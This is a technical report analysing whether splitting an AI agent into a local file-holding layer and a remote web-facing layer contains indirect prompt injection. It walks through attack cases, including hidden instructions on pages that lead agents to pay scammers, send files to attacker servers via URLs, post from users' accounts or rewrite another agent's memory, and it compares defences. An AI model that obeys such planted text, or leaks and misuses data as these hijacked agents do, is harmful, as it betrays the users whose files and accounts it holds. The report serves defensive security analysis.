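# AI agents split between a local layer with private files and a remote layer on the web: how far the split contains prompt injection

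## How a web page can take over an agent, and what the split is meant to prevent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by using software tools, such as a search engine, a file reader or a mail client. Some agents are split into a local part on the user's machine, which reads the private files and decides what needs doing, and a remote part, which searches the web, holds the passwords and keys for outside services, and carries out the tasks. One reason to split an agent this way is to guard against an attack called indirect prompt injection. Someone plants instructions in a web page, an agent fetches the page during ordinary work, and the model follows the instructions as if its user had given them. If the same agent can open the user's files, it may send them to the attacker.

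The split is meant to keep private files out of reach of the part of the agent that reads hostile pages. How much protection this gives depends on how agents work, so we start with an undivided agent.

### What an agent is

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". At its centre is a model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model produces only text, and a surrounding program turns some of that text into action. For example, when the output contains a request for a web search, the surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.

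That text, called the context, is the model's entire input when it produces its next output. It starts with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and it grows with every step. If *c* is the context at one step, *a* is the action the model chooses and *y* is what the tool returns, the next context is *c* followed by *a* and *y*. The loop runs until the task is done or the program reaches a limit.

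Once *y* enters the context, it stays there unless the developer prunes the context. A web page read at step three is still there at step thirty, alongside any files the agent has opened since, and it can affect every action in between. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a safer way to manage agents' memory, treats persistence as a critical aspect of indirect prompt injection.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

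Developers mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train models to use tool output as information, never as instructions. But the labels arrive in the same stream as the text they mark. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how sources with different levels of trust form a single token sequence, which the same layers of the network process with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

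Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field, and the database runs it. Programmers now send the command and the form's contents separately, so the database cannot run the contents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token. He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers by someone who has fewer.

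*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) presents evidence that whether a model treats text as coming from the user or from a tool depends mostly on the text's style, not its label. The researchers put identical passages of web text inside different labels and trained small classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activity, so that only the label could account for any difference. They then gave four open models text written in the style of a user but labelled as tool output, as a command hidden in a web page would be. The classifiers gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88% on average, and never gave "tool" more than 20%.

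Ye and colleagues also tried 1,000 attacks in which an agent summarised a web page containing a planted command to send out a file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model registered the command least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly. This is a correlation, but a companion experiment comes closer to showing a cause. In that experiment, the attack text imitated a model's own reasoning, and rewording it to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The researchers could use their classifiers only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest models may differ internally.

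Models do not obey every planted instruction. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. Newer models ignore most crude attempts, but only with some probability, and the attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

### From a search query to a harmful action

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a campaign the company found on the open web that illustrates each step of a takeover. Attackers built a site that posed as the documentation for a software library and packed it with keywords so that it would rank high when someone searched for help with that library. They hid instructions off the edge of the screen and in metadata, where a browser would not show them. An agent that is fixing a bug runs a search, fetches the page and reads the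 hidden text along with the visible text. The hidden text presents a $3 licence fee as a routine step in the repair. If the model accepts this, it next calls its payment tool.

Zscaler recreated the situation in a sandbox, and 4 of the 26 models it tested made the payment. It is unclear whether any real agent paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam demanded.

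The attack fails at its first step if the search doesn't return the planted page. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested planted pages on 300 queries from a collection of scientific claims. With three ordinary ranking methods, the planted page appeared in the top ten results 85 to 94% of the time. A filter that scored pages for signs of manipulation cut this to 14 to 16%. On the open web, an attacker competes with far more pages than in a test collection, so the 85 to 94% range probably overstates the danger for popular subjects.

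On obscure subjects, a planted page may reach an agent through an ordinary search. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes how the security firm set up sites about niche topics, including one about its own research team, and waited for search indexes to pick them up. Asking ChatGPT a plain question about that team was then enough to trigger the planted instructions. Business research involves many such queries, with few good pages to answer them.

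Planted instructions are already fairly common, though mostly crude. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 instances. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers never display. Most aimed to disrupt AI systems, keep them from reusing content, or expose them as bots, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. In April 2026, Google reported that its own scan also found few attempts at data theft, all unsophisticated, though the malicious category had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

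Both teams began by searching for known phrases, a method more likely to catch crude attacks. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now look more like social engineering than blunt commands. A phrase search would tend to miss these. The two scans therefore give a lower bound on how much prompt injection is on the web, but little information about the most effective attacks.

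### Three conditions for data theft

A hijacked agent can steal data only if it has data to steal and somewhere to send it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced this to three conditions:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

An agent that meets all three conditions is open to data theft, and removing any one of them blocks it. Fetching a web page can be enough to meet the third, because the agent sends a request to a server, and the address in that request can contain information that whoever runs the server can read. A page-fetching tool therefore meets two of the conditions, as Willison noted in 2026, because it brings in hostile text and can carry data out.

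So any agent that browses freely already meets two of the three conditions, and with access to the user's files it meets all three. By June 2025 Willison could list more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all of these cases quickly, usually by closing the particular route by which the data left. Such fixes address the third condition, the agent's ability to send data out, but closing every route is slow because there are so many. Willison had admired the restrictions on the page-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude, but in 2026 a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a hole in those too.

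An agent without the second condition could read nothing written by strangers and would be no use for research, so the condition to remove is access to private data. David C passes on a rule of thumb that supports this: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A model that reads pages by unknown authors should then have no more access to a firm's files than those authors have.

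### The two layers

The split divides an agent into two layers with separate contexts. Names for the layers vary, but this report calls them the strategic layer and the tactical layer. The strategic layer is local. It reads the private files and decides what to do, but has no web access of its own. The remote tactical layer searches the web, calls outside services with stored credentials and carries out tasks.

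A brief is any message from the strategic layer to the tactical layer, typically a task with enough background to carry it out. A report is any message in the other direction, typically the findings. The tactical layer, which faces the web, meets two of Willison's three conditions because it reads untrusted content and can send data out. The design reserves the other condition, access to private data, for the strategic layer.

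A hijacked agent can do more than steal private files. The $3 licence scam needed only a payment tool, and the tactical layer keeps its tools, so an attacker who hijacks that layer could still misuse them.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker considered here controls the content of one or more pages that a search returns, and can also run a server and read whatever arrives there. The attacker doesn't have to own the website where the content appears. In the main crawl that Khodayari and colleagues examined, site operators had placed about 81% of the planted instructions, but outside contributors had placed nearly 18%, for example in job advertisements, and commenters had placed most of the rest.

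*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an indirect injection requires only the ability to place content where the agent will read it. The attacker does not control the user's machine, the model provider, or the network between the two layers, and cannot read the conversation between user and agent or add to it. Malicious software on the laptop or a dishonest provider would defeat the design by other means and call for other defences.

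*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the usual case as having three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent, and an outside source that the agent consults along the way. The attacker only has to write the source and doesn't need to be present when the agent reads it. One page can target any number of agents, and its author may not know in advance which firms will send them.

### One bid, two agents

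A construction firm is preparing a bid to renovate a school. A folder on an office laptop holds a spreadsheet with the lowest price the firm would accept, €4.2 million. A rival who knew that figure could be sure of undercutting the firm by bidding just below it. The firm wants to know which competitors are likely to bid and what they have charged for similar work. A search for this information returns, among other pages, a trade directory in which an attacker has planted instructions to find pricing documents and send their contents to the attacker's server.

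In the simplest case, a user asks a single, undivided agent to study the competition and draft the pricing section of the bid. The agent opens the folder because the draft depends on it, and the €4.2 million price enters its context. It then searches the web and fetches the trade directory, which brings the planted text into the same context. If the model mistakes that text for part of its task, it requests a page from the attacker's server, with the price written into the address. The server logs the request, so the attacker now has the price. The agent goes on to finish the draft, and the user may notice nothing.

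Searching first would not have helped, because the planted instructions could then have led the agent to open the folder, which it had a tool for doing. The user doesn't have to ask for anything risky either. The Next Web's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the researcher Johann Rehberger got a coding agent to run an attacker's program on the user's machine, starting from a request to summarise a web page.

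When the same job is run with the split, the strategic layer opens the folder, and the price enters its context. It cannot search, so it writes a brief asking for a list of the firms that have won school renovation contracts in the region over the past three years, with any published prices. The tactical layer starts from that brief, with nothing from the folder. It runs the search and fetches the same directory, which brings the same planted text into its context.

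Suppose again that the model follows the attacker's instructions completely. It cannot find the firm's pricing documents, because the folder is on another machine and none of the tactical layer's tools can reach it. It can still send a request to the attacker's server, but that request can contain only the brief, the pages it has fetched and whatever its stored credentials give it access to.

Then it writes its report on the competitors. The strategic layer adds the report to its own context, which already contains the €4.2 million figure. Because the model that wrote the report has just followed an attacker's instructions, the report may contain further instructions meant for the strategic layer. This attack is called relayed injection below.

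## What counts as such a split, and designs that resemble it

The two layers of the construction firm's agent run on different machines, read different text and have different tools. Many products and research designs have only some of these separations, and not every separation helps protect private files from a web attacker.

### Four kinds of separation

People who call an agent "split" or "local" may mean any of four things:

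- model location: whether the model runs on the user's device or on a provider's servers;
- context separation: what text each model sees;
- tool separation: which tools each part may call;
- machine separation: which computer, or which user account on a computer, each part lives on.

Running a model locally does not by itself protect files from a web attacker. Whether the model follows a planted instruction depends on the model and the text in its context, and what it can then do depends on its tools. Moving the same model from a data centre to a laptop changes none of these.

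Context separation keeps the firm's spreadsheet and the hostile trade directory out of the same model's input. It protects what an agent has already read, but not unopened files, because a hijacked model with a file reader can open them itself.

Tool separation solves this problem if the part with web access has no tool that can reach the folder, and the part with the folder has no tool that can reach the web. But knowing everything a tool can do is difficult. A command line can read any file its user account can read, and browsers can often open local files as well as web pages.

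Machine separation doesn't depend on getting that inventory right. If the folder is on a different computer and the tactical layer has no login there, an attacker who can run any code on the tactical layer's machine still can't open the folder. A second user account on the same computer gives weaker protection, because the operating system blocks access to the files and a flaw in it could let the attacker through.

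The strategic and tactical layers can therefore run their models anywhere, but they need the other three separations: separate contexts, no web tools for the strategic layer, and files on a machine or account that the tactical layer cannot access.

The strategic layer has the private files and the tactical layer's reports in its context. The tactical layer has the web pages and the strategic layer's briefs. The briefs may carry traces of the files, and the reports may carry traces of the web pages. If the separations hold, a web page can influence what happens to a file, or a file's contents can reach the web, only through these messages.

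### Three types of web agent

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, sort agents that operate a browser into three types, according to where they live and what they can reach:

- Extension-based agents run inside the user's own browser, with its open tabs and logged-in accounts. They can also read local files if the user has granted permission.
- Local clean-browser agents start a fresh browser on the user's machine. They have none of the user's saved logins, but they can read the machine's files.
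- Remote isolated agents run in a sandbox on another machine and can reach neither the user's browser nor the user's files. Some of them, such as OpenAI's Operator, keep logins that the user has entered from one session to the next. The researchers call this variant semi-stateful.

They then list nine kinds of harm that a planted instruction can cause, and the types of agent vulnerable to each. Theft of local files threatens only the two types that run on the user's machine. Theft of account data and unauthorised actions in the user's name threaten any agent that holds a login, including the semi-stateful remote kind. Four harms threaten all types: abandoned tasks, endless loops, redirection to a site the attacker chooses, and false answers.

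The researchers demonstrated several of these harms with comments they posted on their own city guide. Browser Use, a local clean-browser agent, was supposed to summarise a page, but it used its browser to open a system file on the user's machine and sent the contents to the attacker's server. Operator, which is remote, gave a false summary of a page in one test and posted an embarrassing comment from the user's account in another. The second attack on Operator was much harder unless the user had asked it to handle the task "end-to-end".

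Attacks succeeded 80 to 100% of the time, depending on the harm. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the same comments would work on current models. The boundaries between the types are more durable because they depend on permissions rather than the model's judgement. But a sandbox can also have flaws, and these experiments were not designed to find them.

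The tactical layer resembles a semi-stateful remote agent because it holds credentials. By this classification, it cannot reach the user's files but may be able to reach the user's online accounts.

### Three hard cases

A model that runs entirely on a laptop, reads the firm's folder and has a search tool is still an undivided agent. It seems safe, perhaps because nothing in the folder goes to a model provider, but it has the price and the hostile page in one context and can send requests out.

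*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, published by the browser company Brave in June 2026, argues that prompt injection is a risk wherever the model runs. Brave's researchers attacked one product in the cloud and one on the device. The cloud product, Mozilla's Tabstack, browses the web for AI agents. When the researchers asked it to summarise a page, hidden instructions made it open a form on another site, enter the conversation history and submit it. Mozilla has since fixed the flaw. The local product, Cotypist, suggests the user's next words in any application on a Mac. Text planted in a local document made it suggest inaccurate words and could make it suggest the user's credentials.

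The Cotypist case shows that a local model can follow planted text, but it does not show private data leaving the machine. Cotypist takes no actions, and the user has to press a key to accept each suggestion, so Brave rates the harm as more manageable than in Tabstack. If the same model had a search tool, it would have a way to send the credentials out. Brave also notes that local models are usually less powerful and so may be worse at recognising malicious instructions. A firm that puts a small local model in its strategic layer for privacy may therefore make that layer more vulnerable to relayed injection.

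Suppose the firm runs two agents on one laptop under the same user account. One reads the folder, the other searches the web, and each has its own context. Whether the files are safe depends on the web agent's tools. If that agent can run commands, it can open the folder directly, because the operating system gives both agents the same file permissions.

Popular local agents do little to prevent this. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the source code of OpenClaw and similar programs, found that every stage of such an agent runs with the agent's full privileges on the machine, with no internal boundary to contain a fault in one component. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) adds that these agents keep their memory, settings and logs in plain text files that any process can rewrite. The agent treats the altered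 text as authoritative when it next starts. A hijacked search agent could thus write instructions into the other agent's memory without sending it a report. Running the two agents under separate user accounts would stop this, as long as neither account can write to the other's files.

In the third case, the strategic layer is a program on the laptop, but it sends the contents of the files to a model in the cloud. The model provider then receives the €4.2 million price, and a breach at the provider could expose it. This may rule out the arrangement for a firm that must keep its documents in-house. But it doesn't help an attacker who can only plant text on web pages, because the program on the laptop still controls which tools the model has, and none of them reaches the web.

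In this last arrangement, the laptop must still contact the provider's servers, so "no web access" has to mean that the program connects only to the provider's address and the model cannot choose another. Under that rule, the agent counts as split for the purpose of stopping a web attacker.

### The root in operating systems

Programmers were dividing software along these lines long before language models. In the classic account, *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Until then, the part of OpenSSH that answers connections from the internet ran with superuser privileges, which give control of the whole machine. One programming error in the code that read network traffic could give an attacker those privileges.

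Privilege separation uses two processes. A child process handles the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused user account, and before login it can see only an empty directory in the file system. A second process, the monitor, keeps the privileges and performs a short list of operations at the child's request. It checks that each request is allowed at that stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives an invalid one.

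The researchers warned that attackers could target the interface between the two processes. For example, the child has to prove the server's identity with a signature made with a secret key. If the monitor handed over the key, an attacker who controlled the child could steal it, so the monitor signs and returns only the signature. The strategic layer can likewise write a brief that asks for a list of competitors without revealing the price it will compare them with.

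With privilege separation, about two thirds of OpenSSH's code ran without special privileges. The researchers changed only 2% of the existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones, and logging in took almost exactly as long as before. The separation would have limited the damage from several serious flaws already found in OpenSSH. One was in a third-party compression library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have revealed it. Some mail and file-transfer programs had used similar divisions earlier, but less extensively. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

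This history supports giving few powers to the part exposed to attackers, but two differences limit how far it applies to agents. First, OpenSSH's monitor accepts only a few fixed kinds of request, in a format that ordinary code can check. A strategic layer that accepts reports in prose has no comparable check, since no simple rule can detect whether a paragraph about competitors contains an instruction. Second, once a user has logged in, OpenSSH's child process gets that user's access to files, and the monitor guards only the superuser's powers. The split agent has to keep the files away from its web-facing part for the whole task.

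### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) was an early proposal to apply this idea to large language models (LLMs). In this design, a privileged model takes the user's requests and has tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores the text under a label. The privileged model then requests a summary of the text under that label. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary under a second label. The privileged model then has the controller show the user the text under the second label. Because the privileged model receives the labels but not the text of the email or summary, an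 instruction planted in either cannot reach it.

Willison says the privileged model must never see the quarantined model's output, which could contain a further injection, unless the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. In that case, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

The quarantined model and the tactical layer both read hostile text, but the tactical layer can also search the web and use credentials. A quarantined model can only read pages that something else has fetched, so it could not do the construction firm's research itself. In the dual-LLM pattern, the quarantined model reads entire emails, which are often both private and written by strangers. The pattern relies on that model having no way to send anything out. The tactical layer can send data out in many ways, so its safety depends on not having the private data.

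The designs differ most in how they treat messages. The firm's strategic layer reads the report, which Willison's rule forbids. There is some reason for this, because the layer cannot draft a pricing section without the competitors' names. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives a similar example, a shopping agent that must compare products before it buys one, and concludes that standard privilege separation cannot protect such tasks.

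Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The quarantined model could also write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website. Willison later welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that fixes a flaw in the pattern.

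Later designs differ mostly in how much the privileged side may learn. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches. With strict separation, as in Willison's pattern, the privileged model sees no untrusted content. In plan-first designs, a model fixes the plan before any untrusted content arrives, and a second model may then take only the actions the plan authorises. Restricted information flow lets the privileged model see untrusted information only in a limited form, such as a yes or no. Twin Agent itself limits the length of the messages. A split agent that accepts free-text reports from its remote layer restricts what comes back less than any of these designs, even if it keeps its files on a separate machine.

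Some recent systems keep the names of Willison's two parts but loosen his rule. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) protects agents in the browser with a privileged agent and a quarantine agent. Content with a trusted label goes straight to the privileged agent. The quarantine agent examines the rest and cleans up what a tool has returned before letting it into the privileged agent's memory. That step's security depends on the quarantine agent detecting what is wrong with the text, which Willison's controller never has to do.

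### Designs that divide the checks or the actions

In what might be called the reverse split, a model in the cloud makes the plans and the user's device carries them out. A web page that fools the planner can then direct actions on the device that holds the user's data. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) presents a defence for browser agents of this kind that divides security checks, rather than data, between local and remote parts.

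A component in the browser called the Sentinel first checks each page for text hidden from human readers. Pages that pass go to the Deep Planner, a larger model in the cloud, which looks for attempts at manipulation and writes the plan. The Guard, a piece of ordinary code in the browser, then compares each planned request with a list of trusted sites and with the kind of task the user asked for. If the user wanted only information, for instance, the Guard blocks requests that would change or delete something.

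In a test with 1,000 attack samples, the on-device checks by themselves missed 86.9% of attacks that relied on meaning rather than hidden formatting. The complete system let fewer than 1% of all attacks succeed. Much of this protection comes from the Guard, which works even if an attack on the planner has succeeded. But the Guard permits only sites on its list, and an agent researching unfamiliar competitors has to visit sites that nobody has listed in advance.

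*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) separates reasoning from execution and cites the work on OpenSSH as a precedent. The process that contains the language model has no access to files, the network or the command line. It can only propose actions to a second process, the engine, which has all the tools. Before the engine acts, a validator tests the proposal with fixed rules and trained classifiers. It can then consult a separate language model and finally the user. If any check malfunctions, the validator blocks the action.

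To evaluate this, Fokou assumed that an attacker had already taken over the reasoning process, and sent 280 harmful actions straight to the engine. The validator blocked 98.9% of them (all but about three) in its default configuration and 100% in its strictest. Assuming a full takeover makes the test demanding, because the result doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist manipulation. How well the result applies to other attacks depends on how representative the 280 actions are.

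In Parallax, the engine returns both private files and web pages to the reasoning process, so they end up in the same context, as in an undivided agent. The validator therefore has to detect any attempt to send the files' contents out. To support this, Parallax attaches sensitivity labels to data and tracks them from one action to the next. A tactical layer that never received the price does not need such a check for it, because the layer cannot reveal a price it does not have.

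The table compares the designs by what an attacker gains from taking over the part that reads untrusted text.

| Design | Part that reads untrusted text | What it can do | Private data in its context | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent with files and a search tool | The whole agent | Everything the agent can | Yes | The model's own resistance |
| Strategic and tactical layers | Tactical layer | Search the web and use stored credentials | What the brief contains and the credentials unlock | Files on another machine or account |
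| Provos and colleagues' OpenSSH | Child process | Send a few fixed requests to the monitor | No files before login, the user's files after | The monitor's checks |
| Willison's dual-LLM pattern | Quarantined model | Produce text | Often, as with email | Its output never reaches the model with tools |
| Lan and Kaul's Cognitive Firewall | Cloud planner, after a local filter | Plan actions for the user's browser | Whatever the browser sends it | The Guard's list of trusted sites |
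| Fokou's Parallax | Reasoning process | Propose actions to the engine | Yes, if it has read files | The validator |

### A working set-up

Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, has built something close to a strategic and a tactical layer for his own use. He described it in May 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Inside Nathan's Second Brain*, where he asked the security expert Daniel Miessler to look for flaws in it.

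The first part is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on his main laptop. It can search a 1 GB database of his emails, call transcripts, podcasts, social media posts and private messages from the past five years. It also has monthly and yearly summaries of this material and a wiki of about 500 articles on people, organisations and ideas. Labenz calls this agent "high access, low autonomy". It can use a browser logged in to his accounts, but its instructions are to do only what he asks, and to draft emails without sending them.

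The second part is two agents, Aide and Clai, on a Mac mini that is always on. Aide runs on Claude Code and Clai on OpenClaw. They have less access and more autonomy, and they deal with other people on their own. They have their own Gmail and GitHub accounts and payment cards with tight limits. One card works only at a single grocery delivery service.

A private network connects the two computers and Labenz's phone. The laptop can log in to the Mac mini and control it, but the Mac mini cannot log in to the laptop. If Aide or Clai needs something from the database, it writes to a message server. The laptop checks the server regularly, and Labenz gets a notification on his phone when an agent has a question for him. He or the laptop agent can then decide how much to reveal. Labenz describes the message system as the only way the two agents can reach him or the laptop.

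The agents also have a version of the wiki with the more sensitive material removed. To make it, Labenz told the model to imagine it was preparing a new human assistant, who would need people's contact details but should not see anything those people would be upset to learn Labenz had passed on. The Mac mini therefore permanently holds some private information, in addition to whatever arrives in messages.

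In one project, Labenz's laptop agent searched his email for interesting podcast guests. He gave a list of 25 to Aide, which wrote to them and filled a week of live shows. Aide needed the list and the contact details, but not the years of correspondence that the laptop agent had searched.

The split is incomplete in several places. The laptop agent can search the web, so it can have a hostile page and the whole database in one context. It also has a logged-in browser through which data could leave. Moving all searches to the Mac mini would remove that exposure to web pages, but the laptop agent could still encounter planted instructions in the database, which is full of messages that other people wrote.

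The computers also share some GitHub repositories, including the one for producing the podcast. Aide and Clai can write to certain repositories, which gives them a second way to put text in front of the laptop agent, despite what Labenz says about the message system. The message server runs on the Mac mini, so an attacker who gained full control of that machine could probably read or forge messages.

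The passwords have the weakest protection. Labenz keeps those he shares with the agents in two vaults, one they may use freely and one they must ask to use. The agents have the same technical access to both, so only an instruction stops them from using the second without asking, and a hijacked model may ignore it. He chose this setup because the consumer version of his password manager offered no way for a person to approve each use.

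Miessler judged the set-up "overall correct". He has three autonomous agents, each on a separate Mac mini with its own accounts, and his network blocks these machines from contacting one another or anything else in his home. This isolation addresses a weakness that Provos and colleagues acknowledged in their design, in which a hijacked process could still open connections on the local network and exploit machines that trusted its address.

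Both men's main agents run on Claude, so their private text goes to Anthropic's servers. Miessler accepts this and sees little point in a separate local model when everything else he does is already in the cloud.

Neither man reported a test in which someone tried to steal the private data through the web-facing agents, so The Cognitive Revolution's account is better evidence that such a split is practical than that it is secure. Miessler's agents also share a channel with his main agent, which has full access to everything he owns. They pick up tasks from a common GitHub repository and post results there, and the main agent reads the repository to keep track of the work.

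## The argument for containment, and whether the web-facing layer can reach the files

Once the hostile trade directory is in the tactical layer's context, that layer may do whatever the attacker wants. The case for the split is that the attacker still gains little, because the firm's €4.2 million price is somewhere else. The argument has four premises:

1. The tactical layer has no route to the private files except the briefs.
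2. The briefs contain nothing secret.
3. Reports can inform the strategic layer but cannot otherwise change what it does.
4. What the tactical layer itself holds, including its credentials, is worth little to a thief.

If all four are true, the worst a planted instruction can do is cause a bad answer. The firm could still lose money. For example, if a hijacked tactical layer reports that a competitor charges far less than it really does, the firm may cut its bid and take a loss on the job.

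The design's main attraction is that none of the premises requires a model to recognise an attack. But an attacker needs only one of them to be false. An attacker with a route to the files can take the price directly, and if a brief mentions the price, the attacker can read it there. A report that steers the strategic layer could make it write the price into its next brief. An attacker who obtains a valuable password could rob the firm without opening the folder.

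### Noninterference

Computer scientists have had a strict definition of keeping information from spreading since Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the idea of noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. To test this, take any sequence of commands *w* that users might give a system, and delete every command that came from group *G*. Group *G* does not interfere with user *u* if *u* sees the same output either way:

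out(*w*, *u*) = out(*w* without *G*'s commands, *u*), for every *w*

For the construction firm, *G* is the staff who write to the private folder, and *u* is an attacker reading a server log. Noninterference would require the log to be the same whether the folder held a price of €4.2 million, a price of €3.9 million, or nothing.

No useful split agent meets this standard. The strategic layer sends a brief about school renovations because the folder contains a bid for one, so anyone who sees the brief learns something about the folder. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) discusses the same problem in a device that encrypts messages. The device encrypts the body of each message but has to leave the address readable so the network can deliver it. The private side therefore affects what leaves the device, so the device fails the test for noninterference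 even when it works as intended.

Rushby's alternative is channel control, a policy that names the permitted paths and forbids all others. In the encryption device, information may pass from the private side to the public side only through the encryption unit or the bypass for addresses. The formal test therefore deletes only the private-side actions that neither the encryption unit nor the bypass could have passed on, rather than all of them.

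Premise 1 is a channel-control policy in which the brief is the only permitted path out. Rushby notes that specifying what the permitted components must do is a separate problem, so an agent can satisfy premise 1 and still disclose everything in its briefs. Goguen and Meseguer's approach also does not cover someone who works out secret information from information they are allowed to have.

Premise 3 concerns the opposite direction, from the web to the strategic layer. Strict noninterference in that direction would mean that the strategic layer behaved the same whatever the web contained, so research would be pointless. The definition can't be used to allow information in a report while forbidding instructions, because both change what the strategic layer does next.

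### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test, based partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft. It lists three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] the agent can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Meta advises that, until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three in any one session (a run that starts with a fresh context). An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

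One of Meta's examples, a research assistant that browses arbitrary websites and fills in forms, closely resembles the tactical layer. It has properties A and C. To keep it from having B, Meta would run its browser in a sandbox with no saved logins and limit its access to private information "beyond the initial prompt". The tactical layer's initial prompt is the brief, so Meta's exception would still let private information reach that layer through the brief, as it can through Rushby's bypass.

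Unlike Meta's assistant, the tactical layer holds credentials. If those credentials give access to a sensitive system, the tactical layer has all three properties by itself and breaks the rule, whether or not the files are exposed. The split satisfies the rule only as far as premise 4 is true.

On a strict reading, the strategic layer also has all three properties. It has private data, reads reports that may contain an attacker's text, and sends briefs to a machine that communicates with the outside world. A developer who counts it as compliant is assuming that either the reports or the briefs are harmless.

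Meta also describes a way to comply without two layers. An agent can start with web access and no private data, then switch off communication permanently before it opens anything private. The firm's undivided agent could do its research, lose its connection and only then read the folder. A planted instruction might still spoil the draft, but the agent could not send the price anywhere. It also could not look anything up after reading the files. A strategic layer can still request research at that point, but it has to send its briefs while the price is in its context.

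### How much can leak

The premises are either true or false, but leaks vary in size. Information theory gives a way to measure them and to put a limit on what a hijacked tactical layer can reveal. The calculation uses five symbols:

- *F* is the contents of the private files;
- *W* is what the web would return for every request the tactical layer might make;
- *K* is the stored credentials and everything they unlock;
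- *B* is the briefs;
- *O* is everything the tactical layer emits, including web requests, actions in online accounts and reports.

The conditional mutual information I(F;O|W,K) measures, in bits, how much someone who already knows *W* and *K* learns about the files *F*, on average, by seeing *O*. If a rival considers 1,024 prices equally likely, learning the exact price gives the rival 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Learning only which half of the range the price is in gives the rival 1 bit.

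Now assume that the files influence *O* only through *B*. Someone who already knows the briefs, the web and the credentials then learns nothing more about the files by watching the tactical layer:

I(F;O|B,W,K) = 0

The tactical layer can still behave unpredictably, as language models do, provided its random choices have no connection to the files.

The next step is to work out how much *B* and *O* together reveal about the files. We can count what the briefs reveal and then add whatever *O* contributes, which is nothing:

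I(F;B,O|W,K) = I(F;B|W,K) + I(F;O|B,W,K) = I(F;B|W,K)

We can also count what *O* reveals and then add whatever the briefs contribute:

I(F;B,O|W,K) = I(F;O|W,K) + I(F;B|O,W,K)

Both calculations give the same total, and mutual information is never negative. What *O* reveals therefore cannot be more than the total, which gives the bound:

I(F;O|W,K) ≤ I(F;B|W,K)

The tactical layer cannot reveal more about the files than the briefs do. This is a form of the data processing inequality. If the briefs show only which half of the range the price is in, an attacker who takes over the tactical layer can learn at most 1 of the 10 bits on average.

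The derivation assumes nothing about the tactical layer's model, so the bound would hold even if the attacker had written that layer's software. Under premise 1, then, protecting the files from the tactical layer depends only on what the briefs contain. Even a legitimate search query can reveal something about the files, so the right-hand side of the bound is rarely zero.

The bound limits the average leak, so it can still allow rare but serious leaks. Suppose one brief in a hundred contains the full price and the rest reveal nothing. The average leak is only a tenth of a bit, but a rival who sees that one brief learns the exact price.

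The bound also doesn't count anything the credentials unlock. If the tactical layer has the password to a cloud drive with a copy of the spreadsheet, *K* already contains the price. If the tactical layer then sends the price to an attacker, the leak under the formula is zero because the price adds nothing to *K*, but the attacker did not know *K* and has now learned the price. The argument therefore needs premise 4 as well as the bound.

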